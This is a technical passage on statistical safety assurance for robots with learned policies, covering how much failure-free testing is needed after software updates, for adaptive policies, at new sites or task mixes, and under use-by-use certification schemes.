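The company could thus have 180 arms at work after six months. An observer who started from ignorance and wanted the same 95% assurance could let the first arm run for only about three more days after its first two months. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 92% probability that the arms have no fault. The total risk across all stages is at most 8%, since an arm without a fault will not hit anyone.

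When a factory adds robots steadily, the horizon covers fewer months than it would with a fixed fleet, because a larger fleet uses it up faster. Total operating time grows with the square of elapsed time, so reaching six times the present total takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long as reaching the present total did. After one year without a mishap, the company therefore has a horizon of about 17 months, compared with five years for a fixed fleet. Bishop and colleagues simulate a fleet of five factory vehicles that runs for two years before production begins at ten vehicles a month. The horizon immediately drops to ten months. If production instead starts at three vehicles a month and rises to ten a month after a year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months, which gives managers more time to react to new information.

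They also describe how to start operating self-driving test cars, which nobody can claim are perfect. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that the cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident in the next period of driving. That period can then include three times as much driving as the cars have already done. The developer could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. The factor of three is an approximation that holds for about the first 100 car-months, at 10,000 kilometres a month. After that, the calculation must also account for the accidents that even acceptable cars will have.

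The calculation assumes that neither the robots nor their conditions change between stages, which is more realistic for vehicles in a mine than for cars that receive frequent updates. A small first stage may miss conditions that the larger fleet will meet. For example, testing one arm from March to April gives little evidence of how the arms will perform during the Christmas rush. A single dangerous contact ends the plan, because it disproves the belief that the arm is faultless.

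The people beside the first arms bear the early risk. Suppose the stop has a fault (prior probability 8%) that makes it useless, and the policy fails on 1% of carts. The first crew then has a 62% chance of a dangerous contact in its first shift, or about 5% after accounting for the probability of the fault. Crews that join in the fourth stage would almost certainly never be exposed to that fault, because someone in the first stage would already have been hit.

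Bishop and colleagues note that different parties care about different risks. A public authority may want high confidence that nobody will be harmed, a manufacturer may fear that an early accident will ruin sales, and a company that pays compensation cares about the number of accidents. The confidence horizon limits the chance of any accident in the fleet, but not how unevenly that chance is spread among workers. A limit for each crew would be fairer, but the first stage of this plan would exceed it.

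Running the first stage with dummies would remove most of that risk. At the arm's pace, the roughly 4,000 carts of a two-month stage would take about 14 days of continuous running. The stop must be connected this time, because the belief is about the arm and its stop together. Dummies on recorded paths will not reproduce everything workers do, so the first crew still takes some risk. An attendant with an emergency button can reduce that risk further, provided the company counts every press made to prevent a collision as a dangerous contact.

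## Testing again after a software update

Manufacturers of robots with learned policies often update the software, either to fix a fault or because they have trained the policy on more data. The warehouse arm's 299 trials, and any months it has spent working beside people, are evidence only about the software version it was running at the time. The formulas for those trials assume that the failure probability stays the same, and an update can raise or lower it by any amount. Testers can therefore apply evidence from version 4.2 to version 4.3 only if they can show what the update did not change, or put an upper limit on how much it could have raised the failure probability.

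### Proven in use

IEC 61508 lets manufacturers reuse existing software in a safety function based on its operating record, which the standard calls *proven in use*. According to Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, supporting a claim of at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours with 99% confidence requires 460,000 hours of operation without a failure. Fifty arms working single shifts would need 4.6 years to accumulate those hours, and nobody could update the software during that time.

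*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* overstates the evidence when it describes such a record as giving 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. The record puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and software exactly at that limit has only a 37% chance of running that long without a failure.

Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a chip maker's guide to the calculation, explains that the standard's own table is stricter. The table requires 30 million hours for SIL 2 at 95% confidence because it uses the lowest failure rate in the band. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, accepts 70% confidence, which requires 12 million hours at the same failure rate. A supplement to IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), allows proven-in-use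 claims for software only at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

*Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) illustrates the rule with an invented manufacturer of temperature sensors. Its software, version 1.4, has run for over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. The manufacturer then has to fit new supporting chips, which send error signals more often in the hot, corrosive plant of a new customer. The software has too little memory to log them all and starts to crash about every two weeks, whereas SIL 1 allows one such failure in about 11 years. Ladkin calls version 1.4 "disproven in use". The manufacturer corrects the fault in version 1.5, but the half-million hours do not count as evidence for this version, because nobody knows how many similar faults remain.

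The manufacturer recovers by showing that the measurement-processing code is correct and unchanged, and that only the logging code is new. Version 1.5 then accumulates half a million hours of its own, enough for SIL 1. But the next customer needs SIL 2, which by Ladkin's calculation takes three million hours at 95% confidence (his text mislabels this as 90%). The standard also permits manufacturers to qualify software by how it was developed. The customer buys from a competitor that does this and keeps poorer records, so careful record-keeping can cost a manufacturer sales.

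### Repairs that make things worse

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do "unbounded" harm. Suppose the arm hits someone while handling one cart in 1,000, always because it misjudges a long parcel. The developers retrain it on long parcels. The new version handles those well but swings too wide with heavy parcels, which are on 20% of carts. Its failure probability could rise from 0.1% to 20%. Littlewood and Strigini say the only way to be confident that a fix has introduced no new fault is to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure that the fix caused.

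Leaving a fault in place can even seem better than repairing it, because it can require less further testing. With f failures, the hours needed are half the chi-squared value for 2f + 2 degrees of freedom, divided by the failure rate. To show a rate of at most one failure in 100,000 hours with 99% confidence, a test needs 460,000 hours if the software never fails and 664,000 if it fails once. Suppose the first failure comes just before the 460,000th hour, in a test that allowed for one from the start. The unchanged software then needs another 204,000 hours, while a repaired version needs 460,000.

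Analog Devices reports that some engineers would always repair a design fault and restart the count. It questions this rule, partly because it is hard to tell from a field report whether a design fault or a worn part caused a failure. But when the fault can injure someone, the developers should repair it and accept the longer test.

### Predicting improvement from past repairs

Testers use *reliability growth models* to try to avoid starting again. They run a program until it fails, the developers repair it, and the testers run it again, recording the time between failures. A model fits a curve to those times and extends it to the latest repaired version, which nobody has tested yet.

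Littlewood and Strigini explain why repairs improve reliability less as testing continues. A program starts with a finite number of faults, some of which cause failures much more often than others. Those faults tend to show up first, so early repairs help most. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Removing such a fault barely improves reliability, and the repair may introduce a worse one. Eventually, a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

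Butler and Finelli used such a model to estimate how much testing a program would need to become reliable enough for aircraft. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which researchers had removed six bugs from a program, one at a time. Its failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first removal to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures, and its slope implies that each repair divides the failure probability by about four. The requirement was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input at ten inputs a second. Extending the line to that level, they estimated that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, the corresponding estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000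 years.

Even these figures look optimistic. The line is steep mainly because of the first two improvements. It implies that each repair cuts the failure probability by three-quarters, but each of the last three cut it by less than half.

For a modest target, the same model predicts that finding and repairing faults takes far fewer carts than a zero-failure test. Suppose the arm fails on 1% of carts and each repair divides that rate by four. Four repairs would bring it below 0.01%, and finding the four faults would take about 8,500 carts on average. Confirming 0.01% with a zero-failure test takes 29,956. But the prediction assumes that every repair works, and the model treats a program as a collection of separate faults that developers can remove one by one, which is a poor description of a neural network. Retraining a network to correct one mistake usually alters parameters that it also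 uses for parcels it already handled well.

### Pooling a fleet's record

A manufacturer with many robots in use may want to add up their hours across software versions. If 50 arms run for a year without a dangerous contact, their combined hours support the earlier bound of one contact in 33,000 hours. But if the manufacturer updates every arm every two weeks, that bound holds only for the average of the 26 versions. A year with 25 harmless versions and a dangerous final one could easily produce the same record. The current version has run for about 3,850 hours, which support a bound of only one contact in about 1,300 hours.

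The pooled bound would apply to the current version if no update had made the arm more dangerous, since the current version would then be at least as safe as the average. One bad fix would make that assumption false, although it is a natural one for a manufacturer to make.

The record might instead serve as evidence about the manufacturer's way of producing updates. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen n successes in n attempts should expect the next to succeed with probability

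(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After 25 good releases, the chance that the 26th is also good is 26/27, or 96%. This figure could serve as a prior for a Bayesian assessment of the new version, but it is hard to justify. Someone must first have shown that each of the 25 releases met its target, which requires the testing that the manufacturer hoped to avoid. The new release must also resemble the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. A release that replaces the arm's network with a different type probably doesn't belong in the series.

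### The cost of testing every release

If testers cannot use the old record, they must repeat the whole test. The table shows how much testing this requires at 95% confidence if the manufacturer releases a new version every two weeks.

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time on one arm | Arms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 days | 1 |
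| 0.01% | 29,956 | 104 days | 8 |
| 1 in 24,000 | about 72,000 | 250 days | 18 |

The 1% claim is easy to renew, but renewing the 0.01% claim takes eight robot arms used only for testing, running day and night, with people to load the carts. Even then, testing each version takes 13 days, and by then the next version is almost ready.

Repeated testing also gives a bad version more chances to pass. Suppose that twenty releases each fail on exactly 0.01% of carts, the rate the test is meant to exclude. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep that chance to 5%, the manufacturer can allow each release only a 0.25% chance of passing. The test then takes about 59,900 trials, or 208 days, and the manufacturer needs 15 arms. For the 1% claim, the test takes 597 trials, or 50 hours.

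Releasing updates less often reduces the amount of testing more than any refinement of the statistics. With four releases a year and the same total risk, each release needs about 43,800 trials, and two arms can do all the testing. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar practice in conventional engineering, where designers make one small improvement at a time and leave each in operation long enough to build a convincing record. They add that this practice can fail even in conventional engineering, because reinforcing one part of a structure may shift the strain to a part that was not built for it.

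### Changes with a limited reach

Testers can do much less if engineers can prove that an update affects only some situations. Suppose that version 4.3 adds a few lines of ordinary code that slow the arm down when the tag on a cart reads "oversize", and that 2% of carts have this tag. By analysing the code, the engineers show that the arm receives exactly the same commands as before on all other carts. The testers then draw 59 oversize carts at random from the operational profile. If none of these trials fails, they can say with 95% confidence that the arm fails on at most 5% of oversize carts. These are 2% of all carts, so the update adds at most

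0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001,

or 0.1 percentage points, to the overall failure probability. The 59 trials take five hours. If version 4.2 had a bound of 1%, version 4.3 has one of 1.1%, with 90% confidence for the two tests combined.

The proof must also cover indirect effects. Extra code may delay the camera images on every cart, and an arm that moves more slowly may leave a parcel in the way of the next job. The testers also need a reliable estimate of the share of carts affected. If 4% of carts are oversize, the update could add 0.2 points to the bound, and ten such updates could add 2 points.

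Retraining a network gives no such limit, because its parameters contribute to its response to every image. A good way to choose extra trials is to run both versions on recorded images and see where their commands differ most. But even a small difference in the first second of a trial changes the camera's next images, and the arm may end up somewhere it has never been. Designers can restore the limit by keeping the old network and switching to the new one only for oversize carts, as long as ordinary code reads the tag and makes the switch. The 59 trials then work as before.

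Evidence about the light-barrier stop remains valid after a policy update if the update changes no software or hardware that the stop and the policy share. The two-channel argument can then use the existing figure for the stop, but it needs a new one for the policy.

### Comparing the new version with the old

A manufacturer might settle for showing that the new version is not much worse than the old. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*. The testers choose a margin d, the largest increase in the failure probability that they will accept. If both versions really fail with probability p, the number of trials of each is about

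n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d².

The first number sets a 5% limit on the risk of accepting a version that is worse by d or more. The second gives a version just as good as the old one an 80% chance of passing. If the old version fails on 2% of carts and the margin is one percentage point, the testers need about 2,400 trials of each version, which take 17 days in total on one arm.

Testing only the new version is usually quicker. Showing that it fails on at most 3% of carts takes about 1,600 trials, with the same 5% risk of error and the same 80% chance of passing for a version that fails on 2%. Comparing the two versions takes three times as many trials because the testers have to estimate two unknown failure rates instead of one. The comparison makes sense when the test conditions may be harsher or milder than real use, since both versions face the same conditions, or when a long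 service record has already made the old version acceptable.

Testers can save trials by running both versions on identical carts. If three-quarters of each version's failures occur on carts where the other also fails, the formula gives about 620 pairs, but this is a rough estimate because the versions would differ on only about six of them. A sequential comparison might also stop earlier. Neither method saves enough trials when failures are rare. If both versions fail on 0.1% of carts and the margin is 0.1 points, the unpaired test needs about 12,400 trials of each version, or 43 days per version.

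Small losses can also add up over repeated comparisons. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the one before, the failure probability could rise from 2% to 12% over ten releases without any version failing its test. Drug trial researchers call this problem *biocreep*. Testers can prevent it by comparing every new version with the same reference version.

### Policies that learn in service

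Some policies keep learning while they work, so their failure probability may change after every cart, and each trial starts from a different state. Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions rule this out, but they allow a program to change its internal state if it returns to the starting state at set times. Everything the program receives between two resets then counts as a single input.

The arm's engineers could use this by restoring the tested version every night. A trial would then be a whole eight-hour shift of 96 carts, during which the arm learns as it would in use. After 299 shifts without a dangerous contact, the testers could say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of shifts will include one. That takes 28,704 carts, or about 100 days of continuous running, which is roughly as many carts as the 0.01% claim requires for a fixed policy. However, the arm would lose each night what it learned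 during the day, unless the developers put that learning into a new version and tested it.

Mandrioli and Maggio (2020), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, tested adaptive programs in this way, though not robots. One was a simulated service for chronically ill patients that passes requests to outside providers, any of which may fail. It learns which providers to prefer by raising a provider's weight after each success and lowering it after each failure. The researchers varied the requests and the providers' reliability at random and measured the average number of attempts per request in each run. The worst average in 500 runs was 2.08. Their confidence formula is the same as for a zero-failure test, so they could claim with 99.996% confidence that at least 98% of runs would average no more than 2.08 attempts per request.

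Their second program was a video encoder, which they ran on 160 sports videos with four ways of adapting its settings. For each way, they had 99.2% confidence that at least 97% of videos would give a result no worse than the worst one in the tests. They also suggest that the same tests could support a claim about 99% of videos at 96% confidence, but their formula gives only 80% confidence.

Such results cover only runs of the tested length that begin from the tested state. An arm that never resets makes one continuous run, so the results no longer apply once that run exceeds the tested length. Mandrioli and Maggio also acknowledge a conflict between adapting and testing. Programmers make software adaptive so that it can cope with circumstances they did not foresee, but testers can sample only circumstances that someone has defined. In the warehouse, the arm might learn from a worker's unusual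 habit that no dummy copied in the test.

Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, argues that engineers have to test how such robots learn as well as how they currently behave. Kolhar, who tests humanoid robots at Figure AI, wants mathematically stated limits on what a robot may do while it learns. For the arm, these could cover speed and force and be held in a separate controller that the policy cannot alter. For robots that ask a person for help, he would test separately whether the robot recognises when it is unsure and whether it applies the correction safely.

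When the arms in a fleet share what they learn, unsafe behaviour learned by one arm can spread to all the others before the first arm has hurt anyone. Kolhar recommends checking updates at the point where the fleet combines them, including for deliberate tampering. If the arms do not share what they learn, the manufacturer soon has a different version of the software on each arm, each with its own record.

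### Rules on updates

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation will apply from January 2027 and covers digital as well as physical changes to machines, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026). A change is a *substantial modification* if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Retraining that the arm's manufacturer planned from the start would not count, but a warehouse that retrained the policy itself and then needed extra guards could become the legal manufacturer. If a machine's behaviour evolves, the risk assessment must include behaviour it could foreseeably develop after sale. An independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through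 machine learning.

The EU's AI Act was going to add further duties, but a law that came into force in July 2026 changed this. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece, reports that the law removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules and gave the European Commission until August 2028 to write equivalent rules into the Machinery Regulation. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) instead lists machinery among the products that must comply with the Act itself from 2 August 2028. On either account, manufacturers may not have these duties until August 2028.

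Road vehicles have had specific rules on updates for longer. UN Regulation 156, from 2021, requires a car maker to have an approved system for managing software updates and to track which version each type of vehicle uses. Before each release, the maker must check whether the update affects anything that the vehicle's approval covers. If it does, the approval authority must agree first. The regulation does not set a number of test miles.

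The US Food and Drug Administration offers makers of medical devices a different arrangement, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what risks the changes carry. If the agency approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release any change that fits the plan without submitting a new application. The agency published final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024.

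The arm's manufacturer and the warehouse could agree on a similar plan, though no rule requires one. It might allow up to twenty retrained policies, each of which must handle 597 freshly drawn carts without a failure. The manufacturer would also have to keep the previous version ready to restore. Code that affects only oversize carts would need 59 trials on those carts and a proof that it changes nothing else. A new gripper or any change to the light-barrier stop would fall outside the plan and need a fresh assessment.

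## Using the robot for a new task or at a new site

A robot can become more dangerous without any change to its software, because its failure probability also depends on the work it does. If a second warehouse buys the unloading arm with version 4.2, the 1% bound from Hall 3 may not hold there. The testers can recalculate the bound from their existing trials if the new site has the same kinds of cart in different proportions, but they need new trials if it has new kinds of cart.

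### Recalculating the bound for a new mix

The overall failure probability is a weighted sum over kinds of situation:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where w₁ is the share of carts of the first kind, p₁ is the failure probability on those carts, and so on. Moving to a new site changes the weights.

Suppose 95% of the carts in Hall 3 hold boxes and 5% hold soft mailbags. About 284 of the 299 trials then used boxes and 15 used bags. If none failed, the 95% upper confidence bounds are 1.05% for boxes and 18% for bags. At the second site, half the carts hold bags, so the overall bound is

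0.5 × 1.05% + 0.5 × 18.1% = 9.6%.

The two bounds together have only 90% confidence. Even so, separating the kinds helps, because the total variation inequality would allow 46%.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, found a way to keep the full 95% confidence. They were writing about reactor protection systems, where the kinds of situation are different plant incidents. Applied to the arm, their method considers every pair of failure probabilities for boxes and bags that would have given it at least a 5% chance of passing the whole test, and takes the pair that gives the highest failure probability at the new site. This rules out an arm that fails on 1.05% of boxes and 18% of bags, because its chance of passing was only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The worst remaining arm never fails on boxes and fails on 18%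 of bags, so its failure probability at the new site is 9.1%.

They also give a simple approximation that is never too optimistic. It uses the ratio of each kind's share at the new site to its number of clean trials. The bound is the largest of these ratios times ln(1/α), which is about 3 at 95% confidence. For bags this gives 3 × 0.5/15, or 10%. Only the kind with the largest ratio affects the bound, so the testers should run any further trials on that kind. The table shows the effect of 134 more carts without a failure, which would take about 11 hours of testing.

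| Further trials | Upper bound at the second site |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1% |
| 134 carts of boxes | 9.1% |
| 67 carts of boxes and 67 of bags | 1.8% |
| 134 carts of bags | 1.0% |

A completely new test at the second site would take 299 trials. Repairing the separate bounds would take just as many and would still give only 90% confidence.

A manufacturer that expects to sell to different sites can run the extra trials in advance. If the share of one kind might rise, Bishop and Povyakalo's rule is to multiply the possible rise by the size of the test and add that many trials of that kind. For a rise of 45 percentage points, this gives 135 extra carts of bags. Running 299 trials of each kind would cover any mix of boxes and bags. Extra trials matter most for rare kinds. In one of their examples, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of which are of the rarest kind. If that kind's share rises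 from 0.2% to 10.2%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 4%. Another 300 tests of that kind would have kept the bound to 0.22%.

All this assumes that a cart of bags at the second site is as difficult to unload as one in Hall 3. That may be false if Hall 3 receives paper sacks and the second site receives glossy plastic ones. Dividing the loads into narrower kinds makes the assumption more likely to hold but leaves fewer trials for each kind. If the testers divided the 299 trials evenly among 30 kinds, each would have about ten, and the bound for each kind would be 26%. The arm could fail every time on a kind that nobody has tested. If 2% of the second site's carts hold rolled carpets, the bound for that site cannot fall below 2% until the arm has unloaded some. The second site therefore needs its own operational profile.

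For conventional software, engineers can define the kinds by which parts of the program each input uses. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, adjusts a reliability bound according to how much more or less often each segment of code will run. That would not work for the arm, because its network typically performs the same operations on every image. Its testers have to define the kinds by what is on the cart, and hope that the differences they can see are the ones that affect the policy's behaviour.

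### Testing a policy in unfamiliar settings

Vincent and colleagues tested how well people can predict which differences matter. Their policy had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the tabletop. They guessed how two new settings would affect the policy, then ran it 50 times in each.

| New setting | Their guess | Successes | Lower bound on success rate, 95% confidence |
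|---|---|---|---|
| Another red object in view | Harmful | 4 of 50 | 3.5% |
| No other red object in view | Harmless | 38 of 50 | 64.1% |

The policy succeeded 8% of the time in the first setting, where it often failed to grasp the cup, and 76% of the time in the second, so someone who needed a 60% success rate could use it only in the second. Both guesses were right about which setting was worse, but the researchers could not have known these rates beforehand. They also give no success rate for the original empty tabletop, so the second setting may have lowered the success rate too.

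Their simulations are better evidence that intuition is unreliable. They changed the colours in five tasks and ran each task 1,000 times. Performance fell sharply when they made a can lime green and the floor beige, and when they made a square part tan. It hardly changed when they made a cube blue, or when they recoloured the objects in a two-armed task. Vincent and colleagues could not explain why new colours reduced performance in some tasks and not in others.

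These figures measure task completion, not safety, but a policy that can lose most of its skill because of one red object could also start moving dangerously for a reason nobody foresaw.

### How much general-purpose policies lose

Researchers train general-purpose policies on data from many tasks and places, partly so that robots will cope with new ones. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) list 22 types of change that these robots may encounter, classified by whether they alter what the robot sees, the instruction it receives or the movement it has to make. They tested 14 of the types in more than 1,600 trials on real robots, and say that policies cannot yet be relied on to generalise to new homes and objects. Some changes are invisible to the robot's cameras, such as a heavier parcel in a familiar box, which requires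 a different movement.

Recent results on real robots show that success rates fall sharply when conditions change, even for policies designed to cope with the changes. *Mask World Model* (2026) presents a policy that ignores irrelevant details of appearance, and reports 20 trials of each of four tasks under each change. The policy succeeded in 56.3% of trials under brighter or dimmer light and in 42.5% with objects of a new colour. Across all the changes it kept 62% of its normal success rate, the best of the methods compared. Newer policies do better in some tests. In *WLA³* (2026), a policy averaged 81.9% success on six tasks with unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds, compared with 66.2% for π0.5, a successor to π0.

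Light may matter less than these figures suggest. In the simulated tests of *RoboLab* (2026), policies succeeded 90 to 100% of the time when shadows, light colour and brightness varied. They were far more sensitive to the position of the camera on the robot's wrist. The tasks and policies differ from those in *Mask World Model*, so the results do not strictly conflict, but a tester could not safely assume from either paper that new lamps in the bay will be harmless. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) reports that even a slight bump to the camera significantly reduces performance. This matters at a new site because an installer is unlikely to mount the arm's cameras in exactly the same position.

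Changes to the objects cause the worst failures. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?* (2026) describes simulated tests in which two familiar objects swapped places, and the success rate was zero in all five tasks. It was also close to zero when a different object replaced the target. Among objects with new shapes, the policy still succeeded 90.7% of the time with a bowl it could grasp in the usual way, but did much worse with those that needed a different grip.

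The most thorough of these tests covers fewer kinds of change. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained π0 further on three tasks, then ran it on a real arm 2,331 times, covering every reachable combination of 121 object positions, three camera positions and three table heights. Performance fell most when the object was moved by about 6 inches, into parts of the table that the training had left out. It fell slightly less when the camera was moved by about 2.5 feet, and least when the table height changed by an inch. When several things changed at once, the total loss was about the sum of the separate losses. Liao and colleagues point out that this ranking depends on the size of each change. A larger change in table height might have lowered performance more than a small shift of the object.

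### Counting the trials for many tasks

A general-purpose robot needs evidence for every task its manufacturer makes a claim about. For a household robot with 100 tasks, supporting a claim that the failure probability is below 1% on each task requires 100 × 299 = 29,900 trials without a failure. At the warehouse arm's pace of five minutes a trial, that takes 104 days of continuous running.

If the manufacturer wants 95% confidence that all 100 claims are true, the Bonferroni correction reduces the permitted risk of error to 0.05% per task. Each task then needs 757 trials, for a total of 75,700 trials, which take 263 days.

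Few robots would pass all 100 tests. A robot that fails one trial in 1,000 in every task, a tenth of the rate the claim allows, has a 47% chance of passing each 757-trial test and would probably fail more than half of them. To have a 95% chance of passing them all, a robot would have to fail no more than about once in 1.5 million trials.

The manufacturer could instead make one claim about the whole mix of tasks, which takes only 299 trials drawn in proportion to use. If the owner uses all 100 tasks equally, each task gets about three trials. The claim is true for that owner, but the robot could still get one of the tasks wrong almost every time. For someone who bought the robot for one task, three trials without a failure support an upper bound of 63% on the probability of failure.

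### Whether results on one task can count for another

Testers would need fewer trials if trials of one task without a failure also counted as evidence about another. Liao and colleagues do something similar within a single task. After each trial, they fit a statistical model that predicts the policy's score for every combination of object position, camera and table height, then run the combination they expect to be most informative. One of their models, a *Gaussian process*, assumes that similar combinations produce similar scores, and estimates how quickly the similarity fades as each factor changes, based on the results so far. When they replayed their recorded trials, this approach typically took 60 to 80 trials to match the accuracy of 100 trials chosen at random.

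The assumption of similarity is reasonable for an average score but risky for rare failures. Suppose the arm hits someone only when a bag hangs 10 to 12 centimetres over the edge of the cart. If it hits no one in trials at 5 and 20 centimetres, the model will predict no danger in between. The chosen trials also do not follow the operational profile, so they could not count towards the 299 trials the arm needs. Liao and colleagues leave the step from one task to another for future work.

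Another possible assumption is that one task is at least as safe as another. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability*, a technical report on the probability of failure on demand, derives bounds for a system B after both B and another system A have run without failure. It requires evidence that B is at least as reliable as A. For the arm, the assumption might be that boxes are never more dangerous than bags. Then 299 clean carts of bags would support the 1% claim for both kinds, instead of the 598 trials needed to test each kind separately. Box trials would still not count as evidence for bags.

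For a learned policy, such evidence is hard to find. People judge a task's difficulty by how hard they would find it themselves, but swapping two objects can make a policy fail even though it would not trouble a person. Equal training on two tasks also does not make the policy equally safe on both. Liao and colleagues' policy did much worse at the lowest table height than at the highest, although it had seen the same number of demonstrations at each.

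Evidence about a physical safeguard carries over more easily. If engineers limit a robot's speed and motor force so that it cannot strike anyone with more than 100 newtons, that limit applies in all 100 tasks and they need to establish it only once. The limit would not make the robot safe with a kitchen knife or a pan of hot oil, so tasks that involve them still need their own tests.

### Approving one use at a time

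Since test results apply to particular tasks and places, regulators could limit their approvals in the same way. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose approving a robot for specific pairs of a use and a context, and revising the list as evidence accumulates. They compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration's practice of approving a drug for limited uses first and broader ones later. The process has three stages:

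1. *Early-phase testing.* In the laboratory, developers check that the parts work as intended and build a mathematical model of the robot in the places where people might use it.
2. *Transitional testing.* The robot works in real surroundings under close supervision, and testers deliberately put it in difficult situations to find its limits.
3. *Confirmatory testing.* The robot does ordinary work within its approved uses. Supervision is strict at first and decreases as the record grows.

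An unexpected result at any stage can require the designers to return to an earlier one. Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that has to land wherever it loses its radio signal, possibly on top of a delivery robot. They first assume that the drone is as likely to lose the signal as to regain it, and calculate that it will complete at least about 93% of its deliveries safely. If test flights show that the two probabilities differ, the designers recalculate and might then approve the drone only where the chance of losing the signal is at most 15%, which could include suburbs but exclude city centres. To use the drone in city centres too, they could fit a better radio, put up more signal towers or have the drone wait on rooftops until its path is clear.

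The arm's approval could work the same way, with a limit on the share of carts that hold bags. The original 299 trials support the 1% claim for sites where that share is about 5%. After the 134 extra trials, the approval could cover any site where it is between 5% and 50%, and a warehouse could check its own share from its logs. This differs from confidence bootstrapping, which adds more robots doing the same work.

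Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots as Tools for Precise and Assistive AI Regulation*, also want rules that fit the application. They discuss a program that corrects a robot's path among pedestrians whenever the predicted collision risk is too high. Its guarantee holds only if pedestrians behave as they did in the data used to build it. Strawn and Sokol therefore suggest requiring companies to disclose such assumptions and show that they hold. An inspector could check them without seeing the company's trade secrets.

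The main objections are cost and delay. Bakirtzis and colleagues admit that their scheme might look completely intractable, because the system, its use and its context can all change. They answer that a good model directs the tests towards the behaviour that causes losses. That helps testers find failures, but it does not reduce the number of failure-free trials that a statistical claim requires. A robot with 100 tasks in ten types of building has 1,000 pairs of task and building type to approve. Running 299 trials for each pair would take one robot 2.8 years of continuous operation.

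Strawn and Sokol report fears that badly informed rules will stifle innovation. They also report the US Department of Defense's view that accepting only near-perfect systems would keep useful ones out of service. Delay can also lead to deaths, since they say that self-driving cars could save tens of thousands of people if they perform safely.

These objections are weak for the arm's 1% claim, since approval for the second site takes only about 11 hours of testing, but they are much stronger at lower failure rates. If the policy had to meet the target of one dangerous contact in 24,000 carts without the light-barrier stop, extending that claim to the second site would take about 32,000 more carts of bags, or nearly four months of continuous running. A regulator could reasonably require separate tests of each use for modest claims about the policy, and rely on the safety channel for the rest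 of the risk reduction.

Approval by use also requires someone to notice when the use changes. If Hall 3 gradually began to receive bags on 20% of its carts, the bound from the original 299 trials would rise from 1% to 3.6%, even though nobody had altered the arm. The warehouse could set its cart-logging system to raise an alarm when the share of bags exceeds the approved limit.
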